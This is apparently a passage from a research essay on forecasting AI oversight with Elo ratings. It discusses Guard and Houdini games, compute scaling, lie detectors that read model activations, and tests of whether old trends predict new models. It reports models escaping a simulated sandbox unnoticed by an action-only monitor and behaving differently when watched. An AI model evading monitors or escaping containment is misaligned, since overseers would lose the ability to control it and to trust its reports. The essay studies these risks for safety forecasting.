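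In another test, the institute told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Against an equally good monitor, that is a gain of at least 266 Elo points. The newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by a codename, did so in 32 percent of its attempts, so the ability did not rise with every release. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

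The institute's results are a reason not to extend the nearly flat Houdini line in Wargames. In Wargames, models described an escape to a Narrator. In the institute's test they had to carry one out, and newer models were much better at it. According to the same article, models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. A Houdini that did this could get a rating well below its real ability.

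Refusals can distort a curve too. Claude 3.5 Haiku is missing from Wargames because of refusals, but its general Elo is close to the average, so its absence had little effect on the slope. Refusals by the strongest new models would matter more, because those models have the most influence on how the line extends.

Counting refusals as defeats would not solve the problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its test runs, and the 45 percent figure leaves those runs out. If refusals were equally common in every sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The two figures differ by about 250 Elo points. The 16 percent figure describes what the model did when asked, but the 45 percent figure is closer to what it could do if something made it willing.

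### Ratings that change with the computing budget

More attempts can raise a model's rating in a game without changing its general Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, September 2026) proves that making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose one player makes n attempts at a task, another makes m, and all the scores come from the same distribution. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first player has the best attempt, and wins, with probability n/(n + m). The odds are n to m, which is an Elo difference of 400 log₁₀(n/m). For example, a player who makes ten attempts beats a player who makes one 91 percent of the time, whatever the task.

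The proof requires independent attempts, scores without ties, and a way to identify the best attempt. The last condition is a problem for most Guards. If a judge in Debate gives ten conflicting verdicts, it can't keep the best one without already knowing which answer is right.

Such a Guard can take a majority vote instead, as in Backdoor Code, but it gains much less. If each of five independent verdicts is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time, a gain of 63 Elo points, compared with 280 for keeping the best of five attempts. As in Mafia, voting also makes the Guard line steeper, because it makes Guards that are usually wrong even less accurate.

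A Guard can get the full benefit of extra computing when it can check what it finds. For example, a Guard looking for an input on which a program gives a wrong answer can confirm the error by running the program. If one search succeeds 1 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent searches succeeds 9.6 percent of the time, a gain of slightly more than 400 Elo points. A Guard looking for dishonesty in an argument has no such check, so extra computing will probably help it less.

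Houdinis also benefit from repeated attempts, because the tests in Backdoor Code select the first of their five tries that works. If a Houdini succeeds on 20 percent of independent tries and the Guard misses half of the working entries, the Houdini wins 10 percent of games with one try and 34 percent with five. The rule allowing five tries therefore adds 263 Elo points by itself. With a slope of 1, that equals nearly the whole range of general capability in the study.

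Real agents don't follow the 400-point line exactly. Liu and colleagues ran four of them, including Claude Code and Codex, on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) per session. Several agents at first improved faster than independent attempts would have, because they learned from feedback and revised their work. At the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

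An agent's rating also depends on how it divides its token budget. On a packing puzzle, three parallel sessions of one agent rated 264 points higher than a single long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones, with the same model and a total of 100 million tokens in each case.

Liu and colleagues also compared agents with people in programming contests that lasted up to two weeks. In the one contest where they could align the agents' and humans' timelines, two agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them within days. A human overseer might therefore look weak with ten minutes per case and strong with a week. These contests had automatic scoring, though, and overseers usually get no such feedback.

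A fitted oversight curve applies to a particular computing budget and set of rules. If newer Guards and Houdinis are given more computing time than those of 2025, the extra time will account for part of any change in their ratings.

### Whether Elo trends hold up elsewhere

Encouraging evidence suggests that Elo can be easier to extrapolate than other measures of performance. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Because the games have one player, they created contests by running every agent on the same 1,024 game instances. The agent with the higher score on an instance won it, and they calculated each agent's Elo rating from these wins.

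A straight line was fitted to Elo against the logarithm of training compute, using budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Its predictions were then checked at 10 and 100 times the largest of those budgets.

| Game | Training compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 | 5.8 too high |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 | 6.4 too low |
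| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 | 11.3 too high |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 | 11.4 too high |

Lines fitted to the average score did considerably worse in both games. In Craftax, the line did not even fit the smaller budgets well. An agent's score can jump when it learns a valuable trick, while Elo depends only on which agent does better.

The errors still grew with distance, and at the largest budget both predictions were about 80 points too high. Part of that error may come from settings that were not quite optimal for so large a run. If an oversight forecast of 10 percent were off by 80 points, the true figure would be about 7 or 15 percent, depending on the direction of the error. An error of that size is tolerable for a rough forecast at a gap of 400, but these results offer little support for a forecast at a gap of 1,000. The largest Craftax and Starpilot runs extended the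 lines by about the width of the fitted range, while a 1,000-point gap in oversight extends the Houdini line by more than two and a half times that width.

Zheng and colleagues also had much cleaner data. They used one training algorithm, measured compute exactly and trained every agent for the game it played. The MIT study used models from five companies, estimated their capability from votes and used a prompt to tell them how to play. Its forecasts also depend on two lines, one for each role, while the agents in Starpilot and Craftax never had to respond to an opponent. Zheng and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found predictable Elo trends between real opponents, but those opponents were also trained for their games. They were agents like AlphaZero, which learn board games by playing themselves.

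Even in this controlled setting, a smooth overall trend included a reversal. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at three times as many and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents had stopped practising combat while they learned to enter a dungeon, so a larger model's extra capacity helped less. They doubt that one scaling law will hold in every environment. An oversight skill could reverse in a similar way just above the tested range.

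Two studies address oversight more directly. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) report that success in red-teaming, where one model tries to provoke another into breaking its rules, follows an S-shaped curve in the capability gap. They tested curves fitted on one model family against targets outside it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) investigate whether larger models are harder to keep honest during training.

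The method uses a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When the detector flags an answer as possibly deceptive, an expensive and reliable reviewer rates it. A cheap, fallible reviewer rates the rest, and all the ratings go into training. Larger models could have made this work better, because their internal activity separates honest from deceptive answers more clearly, or worse, because they are better at learning what the cheap reviewer misses.

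The first effect was stronger. With the detector set to catch 99 percent of deceptive answers, undetected deception fell from 34 percent for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14 percent for one with 405 billion, a gain of 200 Elo points for the overseer. Qwen models showed the same trend up to 32 billion parameters, although the results were noisier when the detector was set to catch fewer lies.

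This is good news for oversight, but it is weak evidence about the gap between a weak Guard and a strong Houdini. The detector improves as the model it oversees grows because it reads that model's activity, an advantage that a separate, weaker Guard lacks. The lies were also easy to identify from the conversation, and none of the models was a reasoning model.

The detector was much less reliable on unfamiliar data. When it was set to catch 90 percent of lies and its training data matched the task, it wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of honest answers from a Qwen model. With training data from other sources, the rate rose to between 43 and 67 percent. For Llama, it rose from 0.3 percent to between 3.7 and 14 percent. A developer who relied on the favourable trend in model size could still end up with an unusable detector after changing the task.

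The UK institute's findings point in the opposite direction from those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, but the two are compatible because the overseers had different kinds of access. The sandbox monitor had access only to a model's actions, while the lie detector had access to its internal activity. As models grow, overseers with access to internal activity may become more effective even as those limited to actions become less so, so no single slope for Guards can describe both.

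### Predicting newer models from older ones

The most convincing test of the curves would be to fit them on the 2025 models, publish predictions for newer models, and only then play the games. Arena still ranks all 14 models or close variants, so researchers could take every general Elo from the same date. They would need to keep the original prompts, numbers of attempts and Narrator, where these are still available.

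Testing how far the curves extend would require two sets of games, because a forecast could pass one test and fail the other. Games between old Guards and new Houdinis would test wide gaps directly. On the current scale, each old Guard would face a gap 145 to 185 points wider against Gemini 4 Carbon than against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Games between new Guards and new Houdinis would test whether both lines continue upwards, which matters for the later steps of a chain.

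Testing a new Houdini would take a manageable number of games. If it played 50 games against each of the 14 old Guards, the 700 games would give its rating a standard error of about 14 points. Suppose the new model is 150 points above the strongest old one and the fitted slope is 1. A straight line then predicts a Houdini rating 150 points higher than a plateau does, so a Guard that would win half its games under the plateau would win only 30 percent under the straight line. The main uncertainty would come from the old line, whose standard error at that distance would be around 50 points if the original ratings scatter by 50 points.

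The predictions should also beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that every new model plays as well as the strongest old one. If the straight line did no better than that, its slope would be useless for forecasting. Researchers could then repeat the games with longer thinking times or with models trained for the Houdini role, changing one thing at a time, to see which changes make the ratings deviate from the line.

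Engels and colleagues could test the extrapolation on a smaller scale without playing new games. They could remove the three strongest models, fit the curves to the other 11, and predict the results of the missing three. The remaining models span 168 points of general Elo, and ChatGPT-4o is 106 points above the strongest of them, or 63 percent of that span. The forecast for a 400-point gap from the weakest Guard extends the full data's range by only 46 percent. If the curves failed this test, there would be little reason to trust them at 400 points.
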